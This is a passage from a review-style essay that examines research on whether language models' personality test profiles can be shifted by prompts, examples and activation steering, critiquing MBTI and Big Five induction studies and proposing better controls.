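A short prompt can therefore make a model's personality look fixed when it isn't. Suppose the assistant would always answer 5 to "I sympathise with others' feelings", and the target character would always answer 1. After four examples of the character's answers, the model still gives 5 a probability of 0.55, so at a temperature near zero it writes 5. After the fifth example, it writes 1. A researcher who stopped at four examples and didn't look at the probabilities would report that the personality hadn't changed.

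The strength of the evidence matters as much as its length. A single sentence that the target character is 1,000 times more likely to write than the other character would raise the probability of the target from 0.01 to 0.91. An example that both characters would answer the same way, such as whether Paris is in France, adds no evidence however often it appears.

On this account, training that strengthens the default personality lowers the target's prior odds. If they fell from 1 to 99 to 1 to 9,999, the target would need nine examples instead of five to become the more likely speaker. The profile would be fixed only if the prior odds were zero or if no text could favour the target. In practice, a model can also run out of context, or later examples can have less effect.

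### Testing the curve

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) later tested whether real models follow such a curve, using five sets of 1,000 statements. The sets represented psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. For each statement, the model had to answer "Yes" or "No" to whether it would say such a thing. "Yes" matched the persona for half of the statements and "No" for the other half, so a habit of agreeing couldn't produce a high score.

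Bigelow and colleagues mainly tested the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B. They gave it between 0 and 128 worked examples, drew 100 random sets of examples for each number, and averaged the probability of the answer that matched the persona. The averages followed the S-shape, starting low and ending close to 1. Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B produced similar curves. The much larger Llama 3.1 70B began to match the personas after only a few examples.

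The examples did not all count equally. Bigelow and colleagues fitted this formula, in which N is the number of examples:

log odds of the target = b + γN^(1−α)

Here b is the starting log odds, γ is the strength of the evidence, and α measures how quickly extra examples lose force. In the worked case above, b is −4.6 (the logarithm of 1/99), γ is 1.1 (the logarithm of 3) and α is zero. If α were 0.5, the target would need 18 examples to become the more likely speaker. The simple version of Bayes' rule can therefore badly underestimate how long a prompt must be.

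Bigelow and colleagues also used activation steering, which directly changes a model's internal signals while it runs. Steering moved the whole curve, so steering towards the persona reduced the number of examples needed. They added a steering term to the formula, fitted the formula with some steering strengths left out, and used it to predict the results for those strengths. On Llama 3.1 8B, predicted and actual probabilities correlated at 0.98 on average.

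The fit is close, but the formula only predicted results at new steering strengths for a persona whose other results it had already used, not the curve for a new persona. Bigelow and colleagues also estimated the starting odds from the same data instead of measuring them separately. They fitted averages over 100 sets of examples, so an individual prompt might behave differently. They chose these personas partly because models pick them up within 128 examples, so the results can't show that every persona is reachable.

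The same formula fitted a task unrelated to personality, with a correlation of 0.96. In that task, the model learned from examples to give sentences about finance the wrong sentiment labels. An S-shaped curve is thus good evidence that examples add up roughly as the formula says, but weak evidence that the model has inferred a kind of speaker. The model could instead have learned a rule such as "accept the callous statements and reject the kind ones".

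A better test would look at traits that the examples don't mention. If examples of callous answers also made a model less conscientious, the model would seem to be filling in the rest of a character. The P² results are only weak evidence of this. The portrait of an agreeable person raised GPT-3.5's conscientiousness from 3.83 to 4.75, as one might expect from a likeable character. But naming neuroticism also raised it, to 4.29, so the model may simply have given more flattering answers whenever it received a description.

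The account also risks explaining every result after the fact, because the likelihood ratio can be assumed to have been high whenever a prompt works and low whenever it fails. Avoiding this requires estimating the ratio before the test. *PICLe* (Choi and Li, 2024) did so by training a copy of the model on a persona's statements and choosing the examples to which the copy assigned a much higher probability than the original did. With three such examples, the 7B chat version of Llama 2 gave the persona's answer 88.1% of the time, compared with 79.7% for three examples chosen at random. This supports the account, although examples chosen for their similarity to the test question did nearly as well, at 84.6%.

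### Looking for the character inside the model

Researchers can also look for signs of an inferred character in the numbers a model computes while producing its answer. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes one method, the persona vectors of Chen and colleagues. It starts from a description of a trait and collects these numbers in two groups, one with the trait and one without it. The persona vector is the average of the first group minus the average of the second.

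Suppose the signals consist of only two numbers, which average (2.0, 0.5) in anxious replies and (1.0, 0.5) in calm ones. Subtracting the calm average from the anxious one gives the persona vector for anxiety, (1.0, 0). A new context that produces (1.8, 0.5) would suggest an anxious reply before the model starts writing. Real signals contain thousands of numbers, but the subtraction is the same. The textbook lists monitoring as one use of persona vectors and describes later work that extracted ten of them, one for each end of each Big Five trait.

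If system prompts, examples and training all move the same internal signals, as in the work that Marks and colleagues cite, they may do so because they all change one estimate of who is speaking. A simpler explanation is that the signals only reflect the tone of the coming reply. A researcher could test between these explanations by adding examples one at a time and checking whether the signal grows in step with the log odds, including on questions where both characters would give the same answer.

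The theory also has gaps. The 2021 paper proved its result for artificial training text from a mixture of hidden Markov models, simple processes that generate words from a sequence of hidden states. Human writing is far less orderly. *A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning* (2024) lists two further problems: how a model acquires its concepts during training, and how examples in the context pick out the right one. For personality, nobody has yet shown that a model's concepts correspond to whole characters instead of separate habits of answering.

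## The studies that found personality hard to change

A short prompt can fail where a longer one would succeed, so a failed attempt to change a model's personality doesn't by itself show that the personality is fixed. Three research groups reported failed attempts between 2023 and 2025, two working mostly with small open models and the third with ChatGPT. All three used MBTI-style types, at least at first. Their results also included partial changes, which affect how the failures should be interpreted.

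### Two small models and ChatGPT

Pan and Zeng, in *Do LLMs Possess a Personality?*, used a 93-item test with two options per item. For each item, they compared the probabilities that a model gave to the letters A and B, and took the likelier letter as its answer. Each answer counted toward one of the eight MBTI letters, and the letter with the higher count in each pair became part of the model's type.

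The researchers first tried to change each model's personality by describing a different one to it. Bloom 7B tested as ISTJ by default, so they told it that it was outgoing, enjoyed envisioning new concepts and liked to improvise, which correspond to E, N and P. Baichuan 7B tested as ENFP, so they told it that it was highly introverted, practical and fond of planning. They also tried giving the models three worked examples in the same A-or-B format as the test.

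| Model and context | E–I | S–N | T–F | J–P | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom 7B, no request | 8–13 | 14–12 | 13–11 | 12–10 | ISTJ |
| Bloom 7B, description | 8–13 | 13–13 | 13–11 | 10–12 | INTP |
| Bloom 7B, three examples | 9–12 | 13–13 | 13–11 | 11–11 | INTP |
| Baichuan 7B, no request | 15–6 | 13–14 | 10–13 | 9–13 | ENFP |
| Baichuan 7B, description | 15–6 | 12–15 | 9–14 | 9–13 | ENFP |
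| Baichuan 7B, three examples | 15–6 | 13–14 | 10–13 | 9–13 | ENFP |
| ChatGPT, no request | 12–9 | 6–21 | 15–8 | 12–10 | ENTJ |
| ChatGPT, description | 1–20 | 9–16 | 7–18 | 5–17 | INFP |

Two letters of Bloom's type changed, which makes the effect of the description look larger than it was. One item moved from sensing to intuition and two moved from judging to perceiving. The extraversion count stayed at 8, even though "outgoing" was the plainest word in the description. If the target is the highest possible count for E, N and P, Bloom moved 3 of the 39 items requested, or about 8%. The scoring also treats a tie as N or P, and under the opposite rule Bloom would have remained an ISTJ after the three examples.

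Baichuan kept its type. Its introversion count didn't change, and one item moved away from sensing, which was the wrong direction.

ChatGPT changed far more. Its extraversion count fell from 12 to 1, and three of its four letters changed. Pan and Zeng report that it also followed worked examples, but they give scores only for the description. They don't print that description, so readers can't tell how well the change matched the request.

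Pan and Zeng blame the small models' difficulty following instructions, and conclude that a model's type is hard to change "without sufficient instruction-tuning". This is plausible, because a base model hasn't been trained to treat "you" as referring to itself. But ChatGPT also differs from Bloom and Baichuan in its training text and probably in its size. Comparing a base model with its own tuned version, as Han and colleagues did for default profiles, would be a better test.

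The small models also may not have been responding to the content of the items. Bloom's default splits are all close to even, as coin tosses would often be. Baichuan's 15–6 split is more lopsided, but 21 coin tosses give a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time, and it could have occurred in any of four pairs. A model that chose option letters out of habit could also produce either profile. Swapping the two options and checking whether the answer follows the content can detect such a habit, but Pan and Zeng report no such check.

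The worked examples had a related flaw, because the answer was B in all three of Bloom's and A in all three of Baichuan's. Even if the scores had changed a lot, the models might just have been copying the letter.

Another result in the same paper suggests that the test was insensitive to changes in Bloom. Pan and Zeng trained Bloom further on about 400 million tokens of Chinese Wikipedia, and its eight counts were exactly the same as after the three examples. Encyclopedia articles may not carry much personality, so a large effect would be surprising. But because this much training had no more effect than three examples, the small response to the examples is only weak evidence that Bloom's personality is hard to change through context.

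### Twelve open models and sixteen types

La Cava and Tagarelli ran a much larger experiment, on 12 instruction-tuned or chat models with between 3.8 and 46.7 billion weights. They wrote a system prompt for each of the 16 types, telling the model that it was a human of that type and describing the type's strengths, likely careers, relationships and behaviour under stress, among other things. Including repetitions, they ran 11,520 tests.

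They first checked whether the models knew the personality types. The models' descriptions shared few words with the reference descriptions but were moderately similar in meaning (0.67 on a scale where 1 means the same). The models therefore probably knew something about the types, although describing an ISFP is easier than answering 60 questions as one.

The table shows accuracy for ten of the 12 models, measured as the share of tests that produced the requested type. The last column is from a separate experiment that used the Big Five Inventory and a system prompt describing a highly neurotic person.

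| Model | Weights (billions) | Accuracy, temperature 0.01 | Accuracy, temperature 0.7 | Change in neuroticism, temperature 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOLAR | 10.7 | 0.785 | 0.744 | +42% |
| Dolphin | 7 | 0.654 | 0.633 | +47% |
| NeuralChat | 7 | 0.577 | 0.498 | +62% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 | 0.517 | 0.479 | +233% |
| Phi-3 | 3.8 | 0.298 | 0.271 | +122% |
| Falcon | 7 | 0.190 | 0.079 | +8% |
| Llama 2 7B | 7 | 0.062 | 0.098 | +80% |
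| Vicuna | 7 | 0.062 | 0.120 | +67% |
| Mistral | 7 | 0.062 | 0.062 | 0% |
| Mixtral | 46.7 | 0.062 | 0.060 | 0% |

La Cava and Tagarelli call most of the models "closed-minded", meaning that they kept their own traits. The most common score among the unresponsive models is 0.062, which matches a model that gives the same type every time and so is right for one request in 16 (0.0625). At the low temperature, Mistral was an ESFJ and Vicuna an ENFJ whichever type was described. Vicuna had been an ENTJ without a description, so adding one changed a single letter, and it was the same change for every requested type.

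An accuracy near 1/16 shows that the induction failed, but not that the model kept its default profile, because other kinds of behaviour lead to about the same score. Mixtral alternated about equally between INFJ and ENFJ, so it was right half the time when either was requested. Llama 2 7B gave ENFJ every time for nine of the 16 descriptions but not for the other seven, so its type did respond to the description, though not in the way the researchers had asked. At the higher temperature, Falcon's results were scattered over several types whatever the description said, so its profile was too unstable to count as fixed.

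The models often matched a type either in every run or in none. At the low temperature, SOLAR matched 12 of the 16 types in every run, Dolphin matched 10, NeuralChat matched 9 and Llama 3 8B matched 8. For the remaining types, they mostly gave a single wrong one.

Some of the failures may have come from the test itself. In the January 2024 version of the study, La Cava and Tagarelli, working with Davide Costa, added a profession to each description, such as "mechanic" for an ISTP. Only Falcon ever came out as ISTP or INTP, and it did so only at the higher temperature, once or twice in ten runs, probably by chance. Yet SOLAR reliably became an INFP and an ESTP, so it could produce introversion, thinking and perceiving in other combinations. The descriptions came from a Myers-Briggs website, while the questions and scoring came from 16Personalities, and the two may define the types differently.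 If so, a model could follow the description faithfully and still get the wrong letter. Having people answer the test from the same descriptions would show whether this happens.

Adding a profession to the personality description helped mainly the models that already responded to descriptions. In the later version of their paper, La Cava and Tagarelli report that nine of the 12 models matched ENFJ almost perfectly when the description included a suitable profession. But ENFJ was already the most common default personality type, so many of the models could have matched it even if the description had no effect.

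### The same models on the Big Five

Most of the models that failed to become the right type still changed on the Big Five Inventory. Eight of the 12 models had an accuracy below 0.3 on types at the low temperature, and the neuroticism scores of five of those eight rose by at least 44% when the system prompt described a neurotic person. Vicuna had given the same type for all 16 descriptions, but its openness score also rose by 50% when the prompt described an open person.

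Neuroticism is the most informative of the five traits here because La Cava and Tagarelli only asked for high scores, and most models start low on neuroticism and high on the others. But percentage changes are hard to compare when the starting points differ. Llama 3 8B's neuroticism score rose by 233% to the maximum of 5.0, which implies a default of 1.5. When the prompt described a conscientious person, the same model's conscientiousness score changed by 0% because it was already 5.0.

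At the low temperature, Mistral's and Mixtral's scores changed by 0.0% on all five traits. This needs a different explanation, because both models had room to move. Mistral's default openness was 4.5, and neither model scored high on neuroticism. At the higher temperature, Mistral's changes ranged from −5.0% to +4.7% and Mixtral's from −0.5% to +1.6%, with no consistent direction.

These results could mean that a model's personality resists change, or that the model never received the description. Chat software uses a model-specific template to turn a conversation into a single text. If a template has no place for a system message, the software may leave the message out. The model would then receive the same text with and without the description, and would give the same answers at a temperature near zero. La Cava and Tagarelli say that they followed every model's template, so this is only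 a possibility. The 2024 results are weak evidence against it. When the system message described an ENFJ teacher, Mistral tested as an ENFJ in all ten low-temperature runs, instead of its usual ESFJ, so at least that message may have reached it. Checking the exact text that each model received would settle the question.

Size alone doesn't explain which models responded. Mixtral, the largest of the 12, was among the least responsive, while SOLAR, with less than a quarter as many weights, had the highest accuracy. That comparison is invalid if Mixtral never received its instructions, but Phi-3, the smallest model, did better than Llama 2 7B and Vicuna.

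Of the three models with the highest accuracy, Dolphin and NeuralChat are retrained versions of Mistral 7B, and La Cava and Tagarelli note that SOLAR's developers also started from Mistral 7B's weights. The Mistral chat model shares its first stage of training with all three, so that stage probably isn't what made it unresponsive.

In the 2024 version, La Cava and Tagarelli suggest that Dolphin may be more flexible because it lacks alignment training, which teaches a model to avoid undesirable behaviour. But they credit NeuralChat's success partly to a stage of training that brought it closer to human preferences. Both could be right if the details of the later training matter more than the amount. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, because the models also differ in their training data.

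### One study of ChatGPT, in two versions

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2023) come closest to claiming that a model's personality is fixed. In the abstract of the first version of *ChatGPT an ENFJ, Bard an ISTJ*, they report that ChatGPT, which is not a small model, "consistently maintains its ENFJ personality regardless of instructions or contexts", and they repeat the point in the introduction. Taken literally, this means that context cannot change ChatGPT's personality.

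The experiments in the same paper don't support that claim. Huang and colleagues used the 16Personalities test, which scores each pair of letters from 0 to 100, with the dividing line at 50. They asked ChatGPT to be one of five types far from ENFJ, such as ISTP. One prompt asked it to answer as if it considered itself that type, another put the type into a short biography, and a third presented a multiple-choice question about its type with the answer already filled in. ChatGPT's profile changed substantially but did not reach the assigned type. When they tried to change one letter at a time, the switch from extraversion to introversion worked consistently and the others failed.

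Huang and colleagues also told ChatGPT to be one of eight well-known people, and its personality type never matched the person's. But some of the target types were debatable, such as INFP for William Shakespeare, who couldn't have taken the test. When they described a person's experiences without giving a name, ChatGPT could again change from extraverted to introverted.

In a further experiment, the researchers told ChatGPT how its answers had scored and asked it to try again. Its scores moved an average of 3.4 points closer to the assigned traits. The researchers suspect that the training that aligns ChatGPT with human preferences makes its personality hard to change, but they did not compare versions with and without that training to test this.

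The experiments therefore suggest that personality is hard to change but not fixed. ChatGPT's switch to introversion is enough to contradict the claim in the abstract and introduction. It also agrees with Pan and Zeng's result, in which the extraversion count changed more than any other.

Huang and colleagues later refocused the study on the questionnaire's reliability and replaced the types with the Big Five Inventory. They gave GPT-3.5-Turbo the inventory in 2,500 variations, which differed in instructions, item wording, language, answer labels and scale order. They also described people at the low and high ends of each trait. The table shows results for the descriptions that went against the default profile. The achieved shares assume a target of 1.0 for low requests and 5.0 for high ones.

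| Request | Default | Induced | Achieved share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low openness | 4.31 | 3.56 | 23% |
| Low conscientiousness | 4.15 | 3.31 | 27% |
| Low extraversion | 3.89 | 2.19 | 59% |
| Low agreeableness | 4.13 | 3.79 | 11% |
| High neuroticism | 2.35 | 3.37 | 38% |

All the changes, including those for the five opposite requests, were statistically significant and in the requested direction. Extraversion moved the most, as it had on the earlier test. Agreeableness moved the least, possibly because the request was mild rather than because training had made the default especially strong. The request described a competitive person who was "sometimes skeptical of others' intentions", and such a person would not give the most disagreeable answer to every item. If the target were 3.0 instead of 1.0, the achieved share would be 30%.

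The two versions also show how a four-letter type can hide a change. In the first version, ChatGPT usually remained an ENFJ after writing a happy or a sad story. In the later one, GPT-3.5-Turbo's neuroticism averaged 2.45 after a story about anxiety and 2.04 after one about relaxation. The first test could have missed this modest difference, because none of the four MBTI letters measures neuroticism. Huang and colleagues also changed the prompts and possibly the exact model between versions, so the new questionnaire may not be the only reason for the clearer results.

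### From failed prompts to an immutable personality

The argument from these studies to immutability needs five premises, and each of them faces an objection.

1. *The models received the descriptions.* This is uncertain for Mistral and Mixtral, the two models whose Big Five results look the most fixed.
2. *The tests would have registered a change.* Exact matches on types missed the changes in Vicuna and Llama 2 7B that appeared on the Big Five Inventory. Bloom's answers might not have depended on the items at all.
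3. *The models could have done what the researchers asked.* Bloom and Baichuan had little training in following requests. Knowing a type well enough to describe it, as the 12 open models did, is better evidence of ability, but none of the three studies reports asking a model to predict how someone else of that type would answer the same items.
4. *Other texts would also have failed.* Pan and Zeng report one description and one set of three examples for each small model, and La Cava and Tagarelli used essentially one format. Neither group tried long sets of examples, which later worked for Bigelow and colleagues on models of similar size.
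5. *Other models would have behaved the same way.* The studies themselves contain exceptions, including ChatGPT, SOLAR, Dolphin and Llama 3 8B.

Even showing that a particular model resisted a particular prompt requires the first three premises. They are best supported for GPT-3.5-Turbo and least supported for Bloom. GPT-3.5-Turbo clearly received the descriptions and moved in the right direction on every trait, but usually covered less than half the distance to the ends of the scale. The fourth premise is that a model that resists a few prompts has a fixed personality, which testing a handful of prompts cannot establish. The evidence contradicts the fifth, which extends the conclusion to language models in general.

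None of the three papers claims that language models in general have immutable personalities. Pan and Zeng limited their conclusion to models without enough instruction tuning and said that tuned models could change. La Cava and Tagarelli called most of their 12 models "closed-minded" but praised the "remarkable mimicking capabilities" of four others. Only Huang and colleagues, in the first version of their paper, claimed that one model's profile stayed the same in every context.

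## How far larger models shift, and where they resist

Most of the small-model studies asked for each trait or type at a single strength, so they couldn't show whether a model that shifted partway would have shifted further if the request had been stronger. In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) asked for each Big Five trait at nine strengths. They later extended the study to 18 models released between 2022 and 2024, and the peer-reviewed version, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*, appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025.

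### Nine levels of a trait

The requests use 104 adjectives that mark the low or high end of a trait. For example, "silent" and "talkative" mark the two ends of extraversion, and "lazy" and "hardworking" mark the two ends of conscientiousness. Words such as "a bit", "very" and "extremely" set the level, so a request for extraversion can range from "extremely silent" at level 1, through neither silent nor talkative at level 5, to "extremely talkative" at level 9.

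Serapio-García and colleagues combined each request with 50 short self-descriptions, such as "I like to remodel homes", so that the results wouldn't depend on a single prompt. Five traits, nine levels and 50 descriptions made 2,250 simulated respondents per model. Each respondent rated the 300 statements of the IPIP-NEO, a Big Five questionnaire, which produced 675,000 answers per model.

The model received each statement separately, and the rating with the highest probability counted as its answer. A model cannot refuse under this method, because one rating always has the highest probability. This keeps the data complete but could hide refusals, a form of resistance that an ordinary user of the same model would see.

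Before trying to change any scores, the researchers checked whether the scores were meaningful. They gave each model two personality questionnaires, the IPIP-NEO and the shorter Big Five Inventory, under 1,250 different prompts, none of which asked for a trait. If both questionnaires measure extraversion, a prompt that raises the score on one should raise it on the other. The correlations between the two questionnaires averaged 0.90 for Google's Flan-PaLM 540B (2022) and OpenAI's GPT-4o (2024), but were close to zero for the three base versions of Llama 2 (2023). The researchers left all six base models out of the next stage, so their findings about size apply only to instruction-tuned models.

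### Following the order and covering the distance

In 11 of the 12 tuned models, the requested levels and the measured scores had an average rank correlation of at least 0.80. A rank correlation depends only on order, so if levels 1 to 9 produced scores rising from 3.0 to 3.8 in steps of 0.1, the correlation would be 1, even though the lowest and highest scores differed by less than a point.

Serapio-García and colleagues therefore also measured the gap between the median scores for level 1 and level 9. The largest possible gap is 4 points, from 1.0 to 5.0. Flan-PaLM 540B had an average gap of 3.67 points, or 92% of the maximum. GPT-4o and the models with more than 62 billion active weights (the weights a model uses for each token) averaged at least 3 points. The smallest models, Flan-PaLM 8B, Llama 2-Chat 7B and Mistral 7B Instruct (2023), averaged about 2 points at most, and Mistral averaged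 only 0.78.

Unlike the achieved share, the gap doesn't depend on the default score, so a high default can't distort it. But it doesn't show which end of the scale a model failed to reach. A model that scores 1.0 and 4.0 has the same gap as one that scores 2.0 and 5.0, although only the second falls short when asked for a low score.

Mistral's 0.78 may reflect inconsistent answers rather than strong resistance. The model's scores on the two questionnaires correlated at only 0.28, and its answers within each questionnaire were also inconsistent. If a model doesn't answer questions about extraversion coherently, it can't show much of a shift in extraversion. The same doubt applies, less strongly, to Llama 2-Chat 7B, whose correlation was 0.59.

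The Flan-PaLM models give the clearest evidence that size matters, because Google trained the 8B, 62B and 540B versions in similar ways. Serapio-García and colleagues suggest that larger models can attend to more parts of a description at once. But size doesn't explain all the results. GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) gave highly reliable answers, but the researchers rated its response to the requests as no better than neutral. A 62B version of Flan-PaLM with more training for its size did about as well as the 540B version on agreeableness.

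Setting all five traits at once was harder for every model than setting one. When the researchers asked Flan-PaLM 8B only for extremely low or extremely high agreeableness, its median scores were 2.37 and 4.12. When they also set the other four traits to extremes, the scores were 2.88 and 3.52, so the gap shrank from 1.75 points to 0.64. Flan-PaLM 540B and GPT-4o still moved each trait by at least 2.5 points on average. Llama 2-Chat 7B and Mistral 7B Instruct could not produce clearly separate scores for high and low requests. A character description normally implies something about all five traits, so this test is closer to how people use such descriptions.

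Requests to change one trait mostly had little effect on the others. In the 62B model with extra training, openness stayed near 3.0 whichever other trait the researchers changed, while conscientiousness and neuroticism drifted more. These small side effects are consistent with models inferring a whole character from a description, because the Big Five are only weakly correlated in people, so a good guess about the other traits would change them little.

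The study also helps to explain why Mixtral's (2023) Big Five scores changed by 0.0% in La Cava and Tagarelli's low-temperature test. In Serapio-García and colleagues' study, Mixtral's answers differed between requests for high and low trait levels, and the social media posts it wrote also followed the requested levels. They put the description directly before each statement instead of relying on a system message. Mixtral's earlier scores were therefore probably due to the prompt format or the description never reaching the model, not to a fixed personality.

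### Putting a number in the request

Numbers make a request more precise, but they can also give away the answer. *SAC* (Specific Attribute Control; Chittem, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) on the 16PF, an older system that divides personality into 16 traits, such as warmth, dutifulness and distrust. The SAC prompt names a trait, sets it to level 1, 3 or 5, and lists adjectives for all five levels. For warmth, level 1 is "mildly warm, occasionally empathetic, reservedly caring" and level 5 is "extremely warm, deeply empathetic, overwhelmingly supportive". The model then answers questions such as "How often do you cheer people up?" on a scale from 1 (never) to 5 (all the time).

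All three models followed the levels, scoring well below the baseline at level 1, close to it at level 3 and well above it at level 5. But a model could produce this pattern by repeating the number in the request, because the answers use the same five numbers. The adjectives provide a way to check. Someone who is mildly warm and occasionally empathetic would presumably cheer people up now and then, so 2 is a better answer than 1 ("never"). A model that answers 1 is matching the number rather than the description. Researchers could test which one a model follows by removing the numbers from the request, or by reversing the answer scale so that 1 means "all the time".

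Copying doesn't explain the changes in traits that the prompt didn't set. For example, raising warmth lowered distrust and reserve, which makes psychological sense. However, the prompt included a statement that adjusting one trait may affect others, which may have led the model to change them. The result is good evidence that the models have learned how traits are related, but weaker evidence that describing one trait is enough to make them change the others.

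Chittem and colleagues had first tried Personality Prompting, the portrait method that Jiang and colleagues used on GPT-3.5. They wrote 16 portraits, each describing someone high in one trait, and checked whether the score on that trait rose. GPT-4o's score fell for only 3 of the 16 traits, but Gemini's fell for 10 and Claude's for 11. The table gives some scores before and after the portrait.

| Trait in the portrait | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
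|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | 4.60 → 5.00 | 4.90 → 2.30 | 4.70 → 2.90 |
| Emotional stability | 4.60 → 5.00 | 4.70 → 2.90 | 5.00 → 3.40 |
| Assertiveness | 3.40 → 5.00 | 3.40 → 2.70 | 3.30 → 2.70 |
| Gregariousness | 2.80 → 5.00 | 3.00 → 2.70 | 2.20 → 3.20 |

If the scores are taken at face value, Claude became much less warm after reading that it was a warm person. Chittem and colleagues think the method, designed for five broad traits, doesn't carry over to 16 narrower ones. That can't be the full explanation, because the same portraits raised GPT-4o's scores to the maximum on all four of these traits.

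Claude's and Gemini's scores also ended up near the middle of the scale, whether they started high or low. Giving the same answer to every statement would produce this pattern, because some statements are reverse-keyed. The portraits may have stopped these two models from responding to the content of the statements, which would be a failure of the test rather than a change of personality. Counting how often each model chose each answer would show whether this happened.

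### The same request on six models

In *Evaluating LLM Alignment under Big Five Personality Prompting* (2026), Kao and Volkova gave six models a much simpler instruction, such as "You have Low Agreeableness", followed by a 50-item questionnaire. They ran each of the ten instructions, high and low for each of five traits, 100 times on each model. The table shows the five instructions that go against the usual default profile. The last column is the average gap between a model's scores under the high and low instructions, across all five traits.

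| Model | Low E | Low A | Low C | High N | Low O | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini (2024) | 1.15 | 1.21 | 1.00 | 4.98 | 2.00 | 3.63 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite (2025) | 1.17 | 2.14 | 1.41 | 4.97 | 1.72 | 3.48 |
| Gemma 2 (2024) | 1.23 | 1.33 | 1.88 | 4.98 | 2.27 | 3.38 |
| Mistral NeMo (2024) | 1.64 | 2.16 | 1.66 | 4.74 | 2.98 | 2.69 |
| Llama 3.2 (2024) | 1.66 | 1.83 | 2.15 | 4.35 | 2.53 | 2.38 |
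| Claude 3 Haiku (2024) | 2.19 | 3.39 | 3.36 | 3.86 | 3.83 | 1.46 |

If the scores for high and low requests are a fair test, even an instruction this short is enough to show that personality isn't fixed in any of these models. GPT-4o mini's scores spanned 91% of the scale on average. Claude 3 Haiku's spanned 36%, and it stayed on the agreeable side of the midpoint when Kao and Volkova asked for low agreeableness. They didn't measure the models' default profiles, so it's unknown how much of each requested shift the models achieved.

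The models did better with requests for high scores. Every such request produced a score of at least 4.28, except for Claude 3 Haiku's 3.86 for neuroticism. Kao and Volkova conclude that models tend to fall back on socially desirable or emotionally stable answers.

Their numbers support only part of this conclusion. Averaged over the six models, scores fell short of the end of the scale by 1.56 points for low openness, 1.01 for low agreeableness, 0.91 for low conscientiousness and 0.51 for low extraversion. The gap was smallest for high neuroticism, at 0.35, even though an anxious and moody character is neither socially desirable nor emotionally stable.

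### Why some requests fall short

Ceilings can't explain these shortfalls, because a kind assistant's agreeableness has plenty of room to fall.

A more plausible cause is training that rewards polite and helpful replies. When Kao and Volkova asked for low agreeableness, "Insult people" was the item that most often went wrong in five of the six models. Gemma 2 failed to agree with it in all 100 runs, Claude 3 Haiku in 99, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite in 95 and Mistral NeMo in 77. GPT-4o mini failed only once, so this kind of training doesn't always prevent an assistant from agreeing with the statement.

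One item can account for much of a model's apparent resistance. Gemma 2 averaged 1.33 over ten agreeableness items, which puts its total 3.3 points above the minimum. At least 2 of those points came from "Insult people", on which it scored 3 or higher every time. On the other nine items, it was almost as disagreeable as the questionnaire allows, so it showed little resistance to the trait itself.

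In *The Better Angels of Machine Personality* (2024), safety alignment generally increased extraversion, sensing and judging on an MBTI test. This is some evidence that safety training changes a model's default personality profile, but it doesn't show whether the training changes how easily text can move that profile. To test that, a researcher would have to give the same request to one model before and after safety training and compare the achieved shares.

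Models may also portray unpleasant people poorly. A model could reasonably interpret "low agreeableness" as sceptical and blunt, and infer that such a person wouldn't go around insulting people. Asking the model to predict a disagreeable stranger's answer to the item would test this explanation. If it is correct, adding a habit of insulting people to the description should fix the problem.

The errors on low openness seem to have a different explanation. They were most frequent on items about intellectual ability, including "Have a rich vocabulary" and "Am quick to understand things". A conventional person who dislikes new ideas can still have a rich vocabulary, so the model may have portrayed the character correctly and been marked wrong. Likewise, an introvert can agree with "Feel comfortable around people", which was the worst item for low extraversion in four of the models.

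A competing explanation is that assistants trained to seem capable might avoid calling themselves slow. A researcher could score the items about ability separately from those about imagination and curiosity. If scores on the imagination items fell to 1 while those on the ability items stayed high, the questionnaire would be at least partly responsible for the shortfall. Asking the model to play someone who is slow to understand things would then show whether it also resists appearing less capable.

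### Chameleons and Guardians

Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) challenge the claim that a model's personality is fixed in *Chameleons and Guardians*. They argue that the studies behind this claim often used only small models, and that earlier work missed large differences in how models respond to the same kind of context. In their Personality Induction Framework (PIF), two language-model agents, a generator and a judge, paraphrase MBTI questions, keeping the meaning but varying the wording. These paraphrases form the context that induces the target personality.

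In an invented example, the question "Do you talk to many people at parties?" might become "In a room full of strangers, do you keep introducing yourself?" Paired with the answer "No", the paraphrase is an example of introversion that shares almost no words with the test. Wu and colleagues want the model to learn the pattern of a personality from such examples, not just match words. PIF also controls the intensity of the context, up to 100%.

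Wu and colleagues report that PIF reliably changed the original personalities of widely used models into the target ones. They classify most Western models as Chameleons, whose outputs changed readily, and most Eastern models as Guardians, whose outputs showed "pronounced cognitive resistance". At 100% intensity, the Guardians shifted in the opposite direction from the one requested, which Wu and colleagues call an "Alignment Rebound".

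These results contradict the general claim that text in the context can't change a model's personality profile. The two main findings partly conflict, though, because a method can't reliably produce a target profile in a model that moves away from that target. Both could be true if the Guardians reached their targets at lower intensities, or if PIF worked reliably for most models but not all.

Wu and colleagues conclude that a model's personality is a "dynamic equilibrium" between following instructions and resisting them. This explains little unless researchers measure the two separately, because otherwise any large shift can be attributed to compliance and any small one to resistance. A better test would measure how well each model follows instructions unrelated to personality, such as writing without the letter "e", and use the result to predict how far its personality shifts.

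### Contexts made from the test

Paraphrasing a test prevents a model from copying its wording, but the model can still learn the answers. If the context shows that someone doesn't introduce themselves to strangers, the model can easily infer the answer to a question about talking to people at parties. Its questionnaire answers would then change without reflecting much of a personality. The better a model is at learning from examples, the more it would look like a Chameleon.

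The control is to build the context from some of the questions and score the model only on the others. Suppose a test has 60 questions and the context paraphrases 30 of them. If the achieved share were 80% on those 30 and 75% on the rest, the model would have learned something general about the person. If it were only 20% on the rest, the model would mostly have learned how to answer the paraphrased questions.

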